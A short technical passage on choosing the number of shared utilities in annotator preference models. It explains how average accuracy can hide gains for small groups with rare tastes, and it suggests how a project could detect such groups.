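The people with the rarest tastes are also the easiest to leave out when choosing K. Suppose a sixth shared utility would raise accuracy from 50% to 70% for 2% of annotators and change nothing for the rest. Average accuracy would rise by 0.4 points. Bose and colleagues' PRISM results vary by about one point between random splits, so a developer who chose K by average accuracy would probably miss the benefit.

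Bose and colleagues couldn't measure how serious this problem is, because they split each dataset's people at random instead of holding out a whole country or recruitment wave. In a live project, a warning sign is that the model still predicts a newcomer's choices poorly after 20 or 30 labels, even though the newcomer chooses consistently when comparisons are repeated. If several such newcomers agree with one another, the project could use their labels to fit another shared utility.
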